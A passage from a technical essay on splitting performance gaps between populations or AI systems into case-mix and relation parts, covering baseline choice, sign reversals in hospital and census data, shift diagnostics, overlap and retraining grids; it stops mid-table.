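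Fully tuning a model for every dataset takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues suggest training small models at a very low learning rate instead. They ranked 23 datasets this way, and their ranking correlated above 0.95 with the one from fully tuned models of 1 billion parameters. When the small models used a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly.

The rule about planned changes doesn't help someone who wants to know how much of past progress came from data, because nobody is planning to go back and change only one factor. It also doesn't divide a gap into shares. A developer who gains 12 of the 20 points from new data cannot conclude that the new recipe alone would have added the other 8, because in the example it would have lowered the score by 2.

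### When a contribution changes sign

The new data help under both baselines, although the difference between 12 and 22 points matters for a budget. The recipe's contributions of −2 and 8 are more troubling because they support opposite conclusions. In the grid, a contribution changes sign when the interaction has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. Adding the interaction of 10 to the recipe's initial contribution of −2 gives 8.

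For linear regressions, the explained part changes sign with the choice of baseline when (μ₁ − μ₂)β₁ and (μ₁ − μ₂)β₂ have opposite signs. With one covariate, this means the covariate raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. With several covariates, it can happen even if no slope changes sign between groups, as long as the slopes differ enough to give the two totals opposite signs.

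The condition for the unexplained part also involves the intercepts, α₁ and α₂. Quintero and colleagues show that this part reverses exactly when −(α₁ − α₂) lies strictly between μ₁(β₁ − β₂) and μ₂(β₁ − β₂). With a single covariate, this means that the two groups' lines cross between the groups' averages. The pay rules in the wage example cross at 2 years of experience, below both averages, so the unexplained part does not reverse.

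Quintero and colleagues construct a case in which the two groups' lines cross between their averages. Group H has an average body mass index (BMI) of 25 and a blood pressure of 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. Group K has an average BMI of 27 and a blood pressure of 100 + 1.4 × BMI. The lines cross at a BMI of 26. Group H's average blood pressure is 2.4 units lower, and the unexplained part is −0.4 with H as baseline and +0.4 with K. The example has no sampling error and the linear model is exactly right, so a reversal is possible even with perfect information.

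### Reversals in hospital and census data

Quintero and colleagues checked whether reversals occur in real data, using records of intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in hospital, the groups were men and women, and the covariates were age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. After dropping incomplete records, they formed 139 overlapping subsets of the remaining 3,429 patients. Some were medically natural groups, such as patients in one quarter of the range of heart rates, and 100 were random samples of 50% or 30% of the patients.

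They split the gap in each subset under both baselines, using five kinds of model. Besides linear regression and logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, these were a small neural network, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and TabPFN, a transformer that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tables of data. The table counts the subsets in which either part of the gap changed sign:

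| Model | Any reversal | Significant at 5% | Explained part reverses | Unexplained part reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 | 33 | 47 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 | 33 | 56 |

Reversals are common in the first column, reaching 55% of subsets for TabPFN, but far fewer are statistically significant. The significance test is also lenient, since Quintero and colleagues require only that the two estimates have opposite signs and that at least one differs significantly from zero. If the true value is positive under one baseline and zero under the other, the second estimate will be negative about half the time, and the subset can then count as a significant reversal.

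If the explained part were truly zero under both baselines and the two estimates were independent, about 5% of subsets, or seven out of 139, would meet this standard by chance. Linear regression produced two such reversals. The counts for the neural network and TabPFN are well above seven, but the random subsets share many patients, so they repeat much of the same evidence. Quintero and colleagues report that many of the reversals occurred in these random subsets and take this as a sign of instability. We would also expect this if the true value for the whole cohort were close to zero and estimates from small samples scattered around it.

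The case they examine most closely is a group of 816 patients whose heart rate on admission was between the median and the 75th percentile. Men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points (0.035) higher than women's. With women as the baseline, linear regression gives an explained part of 0.021, which suggests that men's condition on arrival put them at greater risk. With men as the baseline, the explained part is −0.007, which suggests that men's condition slightly protected them.

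The two baselines disagree because the published slopes differ between the regressions for women and men. The men were on average 3.9 years older. Each year of age added 0.0039 to the risk of death in the regression for women but almost nothing in the regression for men, so age contributes about 0.015 under one baseline and about zero under the other. Temperature contributes about 0.001 with women as the baseline and −0.008 with men. Quintero and colleagues illustrate the reversal with heart rate, whose slopes also have opposite signs, but heart rate contributes less than age or temperature. It would be surprising if age truly made no difference to men's survival in intensive care, so a noisy estimate is a plausible part of the explanation.

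The standard errors give some evidence that the two explained parts differ, but much weaker evidence that they have opposite signs. The estimate of 0.021 has a standard error of 0.007 and clearly differs from zero. The estimate of −0.007 has a standard error of 0.011, so the true value could easily be zero or somewhat positive. The difference between the two estimates, 0.028, is about twice its standard error if we treat them as independent. Even the total gap of 0.035 might not exist, since its standard error is 0.023.

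Other models tell a different story about the same patients:

| Model | Explained part, women as baseline | Explained part, men as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.021 | −0.007 |
| Logistic regression | 0.026 | −0.006 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The explained part changes sign between baselines only for the two simplest models. For the other three, it is positive under both baselines and larger with men as the baseline, the opposite of the linear result. In this example, the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of baseline.

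Biased predictions may also cause some of the reversals among complex models. A linear regression's average prediction for its own group always equals that group's average outcome, but a flexible model's may not. If both groups' models predict too few deaths, the error raises men's explained part under the men's baseline and lowers it under the women's baseline. The last three rows of the table show this pattern, though real differences between men and women could also produce it. We therefore can't tell how many of the additional reversals are real and how many come from less reliable estimates of the counterfactual.

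Quintero and colleagues also used the 2016 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, keeping 871,849 full-time workers. They compared men with women, Black with white workers, and native-born with foreign-born workers, separately within each state and industry. Linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons of log income, and 11 of these were significant at the 5% level. LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, produced 29, so more complex models don't always produce more reversals.

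Reversals were more frequent for health insurance. Of 183 comparisons, 60 had a reversal under linear regression, 77 under logistic regression and 97 under LightGBM. The published breakdown of the 97 into explained and unexplained parts must contain an error, because the two counts are only 23 and 6. Of the reversals, 33 of the linear and 16 of the logistic ones were significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not test the LightGBM reversals for significance.

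The 33 linear cases are stronger evidence than anything in the hospital data. The explained part reversed in 31 of them, or 17% of all comparisons, well above the 5% that chance could produce under the earlier assumptions. The samples are large and none is a random subset, although the same worker can appear in both a state sample and an industry sample. The number of cases drops from 33 to 16 with logistic regression, which suggests that some depend on fitting a straight line to a yes-or-no outcome. Quintero and colleagues built these comparisons to search for reversals, so the percentages do not estimate how often published studies are affected.

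They knew of no earlier example of a reversal in the literature, but Elder and colleagues had published one in 2009 without commenting on it. Among 12,374 Black and white kindergarten children, the total gap in reading scores was 11.35 points. The unexplained part was −0.27 with white children as the baseline and 2.80 with Black children. Elder and colleagues give no standard errors, and −0.27 is tiny compared with the total gap, so this reversal too may not be meaningful.

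### How often to expect a reversal

A mathematical result from Quintero and colleagues makes reversals look much more common than they are in these data. They choose units for each covariate so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the explained part the sum of the baseline group's slopes. If every slope in both groups is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, each sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the two sums have opposite signs half the time. Switching the baseline therefore reverses the sign of the explained part in half of the parameter space. For the unexplained part, the fraction is a quarter with one covariate and approaches a half as the number of covariates grows.

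The result shows that reversals don't need carefully contrived numbers, but as a forecast of how often they occur, it depends on assumptions that rarely hold. The independence of the two groups matters more than the uniform spread. It would mean that knowing age raises men's risk of death tells us nothing about whether it raises women's. If the two sums instead follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a correlation of 0.9, they have opposite signs only 14% of the time. Linear regression reversed the explained part in 11 of the 139 hospital subsets, or 8%, and Quintero and colleagues suggest that risk factors mostly work in the same direction for both sexes.

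The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Data that improve one recipe will often improve a similar one, so a reversal should happen less than half the time. A reversal is more likely when the average contribution is close to zero, as it may be for two well-made datasets, or when a setting such as the learning rate suits one dataset better than the other. Wang and colleagues' experiment met both conditions.

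Quintero and colleagues also show that the unexplained part cannot reverse sign if the group with the higher intercept also gains more from its slopes, whichever group's average covariates we use. This condition held in 182 of the 400 Census comparisons and in none of the hospital subsets. However, the intercepts depend on where each covariate's scale begins, so a change of units can change whether the condition holds. It is simpler to calculate the unexplained part with each baseline and compare the signs.

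### Whether to average opposite signs

Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report both baselines, and they object to replacing them with a Shapley value, which averages the two results. A small positive average can come from two small positive numbers or from two large numbers with opposite signs, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which. In one of their constructed examples, the total gap is always 1, but the explained part under the two baselines is 2 and 0 in one version, 11 and −9 in another, and 51 and −49 in a third. The average is 1 each time, so the Shapley value attributes the whole gap to the covariates in all three versions.

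An average can still be useful because it treats both orders alike and its contributions add up to the gap. Suppose someone must choose a dataset before knowing which of the two recipes a colleague will use. If the recipes are equally likely, the average is the expected gain from the new data. When only expected performance matters, the average is a reasonable basis for the choice even if the new data helps with one recipe and hurts with the other.

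The lost information is also easy to recover with two factors, because each baseline's answer is the average plus or minus half the interaction. In the 60, 72, 58 and 80 example, the data contribute 17 ± 5 and the recipe 3 ± 5. A reader can work out that the data contribute 12 or 22 and the recipe −2 or 8, depending on the baseline, so only the recipe's contribution changes sign. With three factors there are several interactions, which no single figure can replace, so the developer would need to publish the scores of all eight systems.

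## Explaining why one model does worse on another population

Splitting the gap between two AI systems usually requires training more systems. When a single model does worse on a new population, the analyst can work from its test results without retraining the model. Four average losses then replace the four systems of the grid, where loss is any penalty for wrong predictions, such as the error rate. Each average pairs one population's mix of cases with the relation between cases and outcomes in either the same population or the other one. Test results directly give the two averages for the real populations. The other two averages are for imaginary populations, such as one with Maryland's mix of people and West Virginia's employment patterns, and the available methods differ mainly in how they handle these two.

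Researchers call the training population the source and the new population the target. The case mix is the distribution of X, and the relation is the distribution of Y given X.

### A slope that changes from 1 to 2

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, work through a simple linear setting. X has mean μ and variance σ², the outcome is θX plus random noise, and the model predicts φX. With squared error as the loss, the average loss is

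(θ − φ)²(σ² + μ²) + noise variance

Suppose the model predicts X itself, so φ = 1. In the source population the true slope θ is 1 and the mean of X is 0. In the target population the slope is 2 and the mean is 2. The variance of X is 1 in both, and the noise is the same. Leaving out the noise, the four losses are:

| | Source relation (slope 1) | Target relation (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Source cases (mean 0) | 0 | 1 |
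| Target cases (mean 2) | 0 | 5 |

The loss rises by 5. If the case mix changes first, it contributes 0 and the relation contributes 5. If the case mix changes last, it contributes 4 and the relation contributes 1.

The zero arises because the model fits the source population perfectly. With the source relation as the baseline, the model's average loss equals the noise at every value of X, so even a drastic change in the mix of cases would leave the overall average unchanged. Under the target relation, the model's errors grow as X moves away from zero. The target cases lie further from zero, so the change in mix raises the average loss.

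Real models only approximate this. If some cases are inherently harder to predict, a larger share of them raises the loss even for the best possible model. A model may also fit well where the source has many cases and badly where it has few. But the better the model fits, the more of the gap tends to be attributed to the relation under a source baseline.

The two baselines correspond to different repairs. Updating the model's slope to 2 removes all 5 points of extra loss. Keeping the model unchanged but returning the target's cases to the source mix lowers the loss by 4 points. These reductions add up to 9 points, rather than 5, because both include the 4-point interaction.

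The split also depends on the model. With φ = 1.5, the model's slope is equally far from the true slopes, 1 and 2. The loss rises from 0.25 to 1.25, and both baselines attribute the whole increase to the case mix and none to the relation, even though the true slope has doubled. A large change in the data therefore need not cause much of the gap.

In this setting, the choice of baseline can change the size of a contribution but not its sign. The case mix contributes (μ₂² − μ₁²)(θ − φ)², where θ is the baseline's slope. Because (θ − φ)² can't be negative, changing θ can't reverse the sign. Reversals like those Quintero and colleagues found in hospital data require a less restricted relation between X and the loss.

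### Comparing the populations on shared cases

Cai and colleagues avoid choosing either population's case mix by introducing a third, which they call the shared distribution. It gives most weight to cases that are common in both populations. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the densities of X in the source and target, the shared density is proportional to

p₁(x)p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

As before, f₁(X) and f₂(X) are the model's average losses at X, here in the source and the target. With E_S for an average over the shared distribution, the gap has three terms:

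E₂[f₂(X)] − E₁[f₁(X)] = { E_S[f₁(X)] − E₁[f₁(X)] } + { E_S[f₂(X)] − E_S[f₁(X)] } + { E₂[f₂(X)] − E_S[f₂(X)] }

The first term is large if the shared cases are harder than typical source cases. The middle term compares the two relations on the shared cases. The last term is large if the model does badly on cases that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

The analyst has no sample from the shared distribution, so they build one by reweighting the cases they have. They train a classifier to predict from X alone which population a case came from. Each source case is then weighted by the predicted probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the predicted probability that it came from the source. These weights assume equal numbers of cases from each population, and unequal numbers require a correction. Cases that the classifier confidently places in their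 own population get almost no weight. The weighted averages of the model's recorded losses estimate E_S[f₁(X)] and E_S[f₂(X)].

The employment model's accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. The three terms are 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7, so only the second, for the changed relation between covariates and employment, clearly differs from zero. Cai and colleagues had set up the test by leaving out education, which affects employment and is higher on average in Maryland. When they added it to the covariates and refitted the model on West Virginian data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

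The diagnosis pointed to a useful repair, but it depended on which variables were in the data. If education had been one of the covariates, the difference in education between the states would have counted as case mix. Leaving out education has the same effect here as leaving out night shifts in the wage example.

In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 of the 17.4 points of lost accuracy to cases that were rare or absent in the source. This was correct, because the researchers had changed only the sampling. But the method can't detect a change in the relation for such cases. The source has no older people to compare with, so the method counts any high loss among them as case mix, whatever its cause.

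**Satellite images.** The method also works with a neural network's internal features in place of X. Cai and colleagues used this to study models that classify land use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different balance of world regions. One model used standard training. The other used DANN, a technique that looks for features whose distribution is hard to tell apart between training and target images. The losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

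| Part of the drop | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cases harder than typical training cases | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation on shared cases | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Cases rare or absent in training | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN removed most of the case-mix contribution, as its designers intended, but the relation's contribution grew by almost as much, and the model was no more accurate on the target images. X differs between the two columns because each model has its own features. A small case-mix term is a poor goal for training, because a network whose features were identical for every image would have no case-mix contribution, and the relation would account for the entire drop.

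Choosing a shared distribution replaces choosing a baseline. If we used the source's case mix as the shared distribution, the case mix would change last, under the target relation. If we used the target's, the case mix would change first, under the source relation. In the slope example, the formula above gives 0, 1.6 and 3.4. The first and third terms come from the case mix, which contributes 3.4 in total, and the second comes from the relation.

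These figures lie between the two single-baseline answers, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the source is 75% young, 20% middle-aged and 5% old, while the target is 5% young, 20% middle-aged and 75% old. The model's error rate is 20% for every group in both populations, except for middle-aged people in the target, where it is 30%. With either ordinary baseline, the relation accounts for all of the 2-point gap. The shared distribution is 52% middle-aged, so the relation's term becomes 5.2 points and the case-mix terms add up to −3.2.

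The 5.2 points are a sound estimate of how much worse the model does on comparable cases, but the −3.2 is not evidence that the target's case mix is easier. Cai and colleagues report that other definitions of the shared distribution gave much the same qualitative conclusions in their experiments, which is some reassurance about those data sets.

### Averaging over causal mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues divide the change between populations into changes in causal mechanisms. They use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as vital signs given age. An analyst who knows the graph can imagine any set of mechanisms changing to their target form while the rest keep their source form.

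Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss in each imaginary population by reweighting the source cases. Each case's weight is a product of ratios, one for each changed mechanism, which they get from classifiers trained to tell source from target cases. A mechanism's contribution is its Shapley value, which is the effect of changing it, averaged over every order in which the mechanisms could be changed.

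The graph is necessary because a single change can alter both the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X. Suppose a model predicts a disease from a symptom that the disease causes. The symptom appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. If the share of ill people rises from 10% to 30%, the share with the symptom rises from 26% to 38%, and the chance that someone with the symptom is ill rises from 31% to 63%. The case mix and the relation between symptom and disease have both changed, although the only cause was a rise in the share of ill people. If X caused the disease instead, as smoking does, a change in the number of smokers could leave the disease rate among smokers unchanged.

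Zhang and colleagues give a linear version in which the loss rises by the same amount whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but the whole increase is attributed to the mechanism for X in one case and to the mechanism for Y in the other. Observational data generally can't show which variable causes the other, so someone has to supply that knowledge. In a simulation where only the relation changed, none of the increase was attributed to the case mix under the correct causal graph, but it was split between two mechanisms when the arrow was reversed.

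One of their real-data tests used records from US intensive-care units. They trained a model on patients from four Midwestern hospitals to predict death, then applied it to patients from four Southern ones. They also removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution.

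After the researchers added older patients to the training data and retrained, the increase in the Brier score between regions was 36.6% smaller. This figure needn't match the attributed percentage, because the attribution describes the old model and retraining produces a new one. The method did find a shift that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The evidence on the remaining mechanisms is weaker, since their true contributions are unknown and the graph was based on earlier work that partly inferred it from the same database.

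Averaging over both orders removes the need to choose a baseline. In the slope example, the case mix contributes (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and the relation contributes (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Swapping source and target now changes only the signs of these contributions, whereas with a single baseline it can also change their sizes. However, the average of 2 doesn't show that the case mix contributes 0 in one order and 4 in the other.

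### Breaking the gap down by variable

If the relation has changed, a developer will want to know which variables are involved. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Jean Feng and colleagues present a method for identifying them without a full causal graph. The analyst only has to divide the covariates into basic ones, such as demographics, and the rest, such as diagnoses. The method then changes the basic covariates, the remaining covariates and the relation, always in that order.

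This order settles the baseline. Both groups of covariates change under the source relation, and the relation changes last, over the target's cases. The slope example shows how much the order matters, even when the analyst has perfect information:

| How the method handles the baseline | Case mix | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix always changes first | 0 | 5 |
| Average of both orders | 2 | 3 |
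| Shared distribution | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Case mix always changes last | 4 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues score a variable by supposing that the populations differ only through that variable. They then calculate how much of the variation in accuracy loss across different kinds of people this change would reproduce. They use Shapley values to divide the total among the variables. The score resembles the R² of a regression, so it describes where accuracy fell but not how many percentage points of the loss are due to each variable.

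They applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for patients with heart failure, and the difference in case mix accounted for most of the drop. Almost every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to explain the drop. The method singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

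In their other example, a model predicted who had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, and income was the most important variable. The fixed order may have contributed to this result, since a source baseline makes a change in case mix appear to have little effect on a well-fitted model. The order is less likely to explain the hospital result, where case mix came out as the main cause even though the order tends to understate its effect.

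**Searching for affected subgroups.** The same research group then developed a method for finding subgroups in which performance has dropped. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that performance can fall much further for some patients even when it falls only from 85% to 83% overall. The analyst sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable drop, then tests statistically whether any subgroup exceeds that drop because of a changed case mix or a changed relation. This method also uses a fixed order, in which the case mix changes first, under the source relation.

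If a test finds such a subgroup, Singh and colleagues run further tests to find a few variables that could explain the drop. They keep each candidate explanation unless the data reject it. The tests don't require assuming that any candidate is correct, an advantage over methods that need a causal graph. But a small data set may not provide enough evidence to reject many candidates, so a long list of variables can simply mean that the evidence is weak.

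Many tools for explaining machine learning models split a complicated function into a constant, a part for each variable and parts for combinations of variables. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing these parts between populations can be misleading. With two common tools, the parts can differ even when the relation between the variables and the outcome is the same in both populations.

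Suppose a model's error rate is 10% plus 0.2 points per year of age at two hospitals. Patients average 50 years at hospital 1 and 60 at hospital 2, so the error rates are 20% and 22%. Functional ANOVA, one of the two tools, centres each part on the population's own average. It writes the same function in two ways:

Hospital 1: error = 20 + 0.2 × (age − 50)

Hospital 2: error = 22 + 0.2 × (age − 60)

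If we replace hospital 1's parts with hospital 2's while keeping hospital 1's patients, the constant contributes +2 points, and the average of the age part falls from 0 to 0.2 × (50 − 60) = −2. The breakdown makes it look as if age affects errors differently at the two hospitals, although the relation is identical. The false contributions cancel, so the total for the relation is still zero, but anyone who reads the parts separately will be misled, as in the earlier split of an unexplained wage gap into intercepts and slopes.

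The other tool, accumulated local effects, adds up small changes in the function as one variable increases. It goes wrong in a similar way when the effect of one variable depends on another. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues prove that functional ANOVA is safe for every possible function only if both populations have the same distribution of X, in which case there is no difference in case mix to explain.

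A decomposition that does not depend on either population's case mix avoids the error. An early version of functional ANOVA does this by averaging evenly over a fixed range of inputs, but that range may include combinations that occur in neither population, where a flexible model's values can be meaningless. We could instead use one realistic case mix for both functions, such as the shared distribution. Identical relations would then have identical parts, but the size of each part would again depend on which case mix we chose as the baseline.

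In *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, Koh (2026) changes the Shapley approach to work in two steps. The first step treats all the covariates as one group and divides the gap between case mix and relation. The second divides the case-mix part among the individual covariates. With this procedure, known as the Owen value, the main split no longer depends on the number of covariates.

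The same idea would fix a problem with the two-by-two grid. Splitting the recipe into architecture and optimizer lowered the data's Shapley value from 17 to 15.3 points, and grouping the two parts would restore it to 17. That value is still an average of both orders, though, and for linear relations it equals Reimers's equal-weights compromise.

The other change is in how patients are paired when swapping one covariate at a time. If we give a patient from group B the age of a patient from group A but keep the original blood pressure, the result depends on which two patients we pair. Random pairing breaks the link between age and blood pressure, so swapping ages could change the average prediction even when the groups are identical. Koh chooses the pairing that changes the patients least. If the groups have the same case mix, this pairs each patient with an identical one, so the swap has no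 effect.

Koh designed the method for differences in average outcomes and demonstrated it on the body mass index of British and American men. An analyst could apply it to a model's performance by using the model's loss as the outcome. In the slope example, this would again attribute 2 to the case mix and 3 to the relation. The method gives more careful figures for individual covariates, but it does not determine which baseline suits a developer's decision.

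### Newer diagnostics with a hidden order

Some recent methods present the split as a series of checks, which makes the choice of baseline easy to miss. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) concerns credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining decline to "intrinsic model degradation".

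In the slope example, the result of such a procedure would depend on which cases the analyst reweights. Reweighting the source cases to resemble the target cases would explain none of the increase, leaving all 5 points as model degradation. Reweighting the target cases to resemble the source cases would explain 4 points and leave 1. Both versions check the case mix first, so readers can't identify the baseline from the order of the checks alone.

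*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) measures how far two data sets differ instead of how much a model's loss changes. One classifier guesses which data set a case came from using X alone, and another uses both X and Y. If knowing Y improves the guesses, the relation must differ. With Z as the label of the data set and I as mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, the total difference splits exactly:

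I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

This split has no interaction term, but it still depends on the order of the terms. We could equally well start with Y and then add X given Y, which would divide the same total differently. The measure also does not depend on the model. When φ = 1.5 in the slope example, it would detect the changed relation even though that change contributes nothing to the gap. A developer can use it to learn that something has changed, but not whether the change matters for a particular model.

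*TRACE* (2026) covers replacing a model with one trained on shifted data. It gives an upper limit on how much the loss on the source population could change, with separate penalties for the difference between the models and for covariate shift. This limit can help a developer decide whether the replacement is safe to deploy. Its parts are not shares of the actual change, because they add up to the limit, which may be much larger.

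### When the populations barely overlap

All these splits become unreliable when few kinds of cases occur in both populations. In *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, Flachaire and Picard (2025) define the requirement, known as overlap, as a probability above 0 and below 1 that a case belongs to group 1, for every value of X. They note that larger data sets and more flexible methods worsen the problem. With enough covariates, a good classifier may be able to distinguish almost all source cases from almost all target cases.

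The consequences depend on the estimation method. A regression has to extrapolate, predicting outcomes for cases unlike any in its data. Reweighting avoids extrapolation but can rely on a few unusual cases. In the slope example, half of the target cases have X above 2, but only 2.3% of the source cases do. Reweighting the source to match the target gives a source case at X = 4 a weight of about 400. A thousand source cases then provide roughly as much information as 18 equally weighted ones.

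The two baselines need different kinds of overlap. *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (2024) explains that applying one group's relation to another group's cases requires the first group to include every kind of case found in the second. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients of all ages and then uses it only for those over 80. We can estimate how the source relation would apply to the target's cases, because the source includes patients over 80, but we can't estimate how the target relation would apply to a 30-year-old. Only one baseline is then available, so we can't average the two orders.

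Most decomposition methods drop the cases that lie outside the common range. This makes the calculation possible, but the gap among the remaining cases may be larger or smaller than the gap between the full populations. Cai and colleagues keep the full gap by including the cases outside the common range in their case-mix terms. They state that their decomposition is not valid if there are no shared cases.

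Flachaire and Picard recommend considering a baseline based on Neumark's pooled regression. If e(X) is the probability that a case with covariates X belongs to group 1, the reference relation is

r(X) = e(X)f₁(X) + (1 − e(X))f₂(X)

This reference is the average outcome at X among all cases, regardless of group. At values of X where nearly all cases come from one group, it is nearly the same as that group's own average. An analyst can therefore estimate it without extrapolating or using extreme weights.

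The drawback is that cases found in only one group contribute nothing to the unexplained part, because the method compares their outcomes with themselves. In the slope example with equally large samples, the case mix contributes 4.3 and the relation 0.7, which is less than the 1 or 5 it contributes under a single baseline. Flachaire and Picard prove that the pooled reference always gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard references if the difference between the groups is the same at every X. They also show that this need not hold when the difference varies.

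Adding covariates can make the problem worse. A person's county, for example, identifies whether they live in West Virginia or Maryland. Adding it to the employment data would leave no overlap between the two states, and the pooled reference would attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the case mix. Flachaire and Picard therefore warn against including variables that are related to group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. The two-classifier measure has the same weakness, because once X identifies the data set, Y can add no information about which data set a person belongs to.

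They conclude that assumptions about the economy should determine the choice of reference. For wages, those assumptions come from Neumark's theory of the labour market. There is no obvious equivalent theory for a model's loss on two populations, so although the pooled reference makes the calculation more stable, it gives no reason to prefer its answer.

A simple report on overlap would help readers judge any of these splits. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this for job advertisements, comparing later periods with 2021. Some combinations of occupation, seniority and industry appear in only one period, and a threefold decomposition can count their effect as interaction. The study therefore reports the share of each period's advertisements in combinations common to both, and how much the average for those combinations differs from the overall average. For an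 AI model, the equivalent would be the share of source and target cases in the common range, and the performance gap before and after dropping cases outside it.

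## Comparing two systems by retraining them on each other's data

When one model is used on two populations, reweighting test cases can supply a missing average, but only a new training run can show how a recipe would have performed with other training data. These runs are expensive, so many published comparisons fill in only part of the two-by-two grid, which limits what readers can conclude about the gap.

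### Filling the grid

The developer first needs a test that favours neither dataset. Loss on held-out text is convenient, but a model usually does better on text that resembles its own training data. Even within a single project, loss can rank models differently from benchmarks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the Russian technology company Yandex, compares rankings of trial models by loss and by average benchmark score. The score for agreement between the two rankings was only 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents. It was between 87% and 94% for other collections of code, web pages and benchmark text, although Yandex had selected the code partly because it agreed with programming benchmarks.

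The developer then trains the four systems. Even if two of them already exist, training all four afresh is safer, because new runs would have to match the old ones in every detail that isn't under study, and developers rarely publish all of these details for a finished system. Under Manifund's proposal, for example, an experiment that swaps only the data would hold constant the architecture, tokenizer, optimizer, settings, training code, numeric precision and evaluation procedure.

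The compute budget that the four systems share can be set in tokens, arithmetic operations or hours on the same hardware. A budget in hours lets a recipe that runs fast on current chips process more text than a slower one.

Wang and colleagues' reversal showed that keeping the settings constant, as in the Manifund proposal, is risky. If the developer tunes each system separately, all four should get equal effort and the same measure of success. The choice of measure can also change the result. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the predicted best learning rate rose from 0.00051 to 0.00082 when the developers used different text to measure loss.

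Finally, the developer repeats the runs with several random seeds, since scores vary slightly even between runs with identical data and settings. If they try three learning rates for each of the four combinations of model and data, then run the best one three more times, they need six runs per combination, or 24 in total. They should leave the winning run from the search out of the final average, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky runs.

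With the averages in hand, the developer can calculate the split in both orders, along with the interaction. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ and each system has n runs, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| A factor's contribution under one baseline | √2 × σ/√n |
| Its average contribution over both baselines | σ/√n |
| The interaction | 2 × σ/√n |

If σ is 2 points and each of the earlier scores (60, 72, 58 and 80) is an average of four runs, the data contribute 12 ± 1.4 or 22 ± 1.4 points, depending on the baseline. The interaction is 10 ± 2 points, so the choice of baseline clearly matters. But the recipe's contribution on the old data is −2 ± 1.4 points, which is only weak evidence that the new recipe lowers the score there.

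The average over both baselines is the most precise of the three quantities, and the interaction is the least precise. An experiment with few seeds can therefore estimate the average well but provide little evidence about whether the baseline matters. Even if it detects no interaction, the two orders may still give quite different answers.

Some teams deliberately fill just one row or column. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained all 64 of its models on the same text collection to compare architectures. It cites Nvidia runs in which models of the same size, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 60.1 on ten tasks with this collection, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. The spread of about 7 points is larger than the benefit of the architectural change, so different training data could easily have hidden or exaggerated that benefit. Using one collection prevents this, but it measures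 the architecture's contribution under only one baseline.

LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets and models, took the opposite approach in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*. It trained one reference recipe on eight datasets at four model sizes and released all the models. Another team could train its own recipe on two of those datasets and use LAION's models to complete a two-by-two grid of recipes and datasets, provided that it matched LAION's tokenizer, training budget and tests.

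### One order of changes

Yandex's developers wanted to know how much their new data, architecture and settings had each contributed. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, they describe training four configurations from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first combined an existing architecture, Qwen3-Next, with an older mixture of texts and baseline settings. They then introduced the new data, the new architecture and the new settings in that order, keeping each earlier change. The average scores were:

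| Tasks | Baseline | + Data | + Architecture | + Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.25 | 60.08 | 61.35 | 62.30 |
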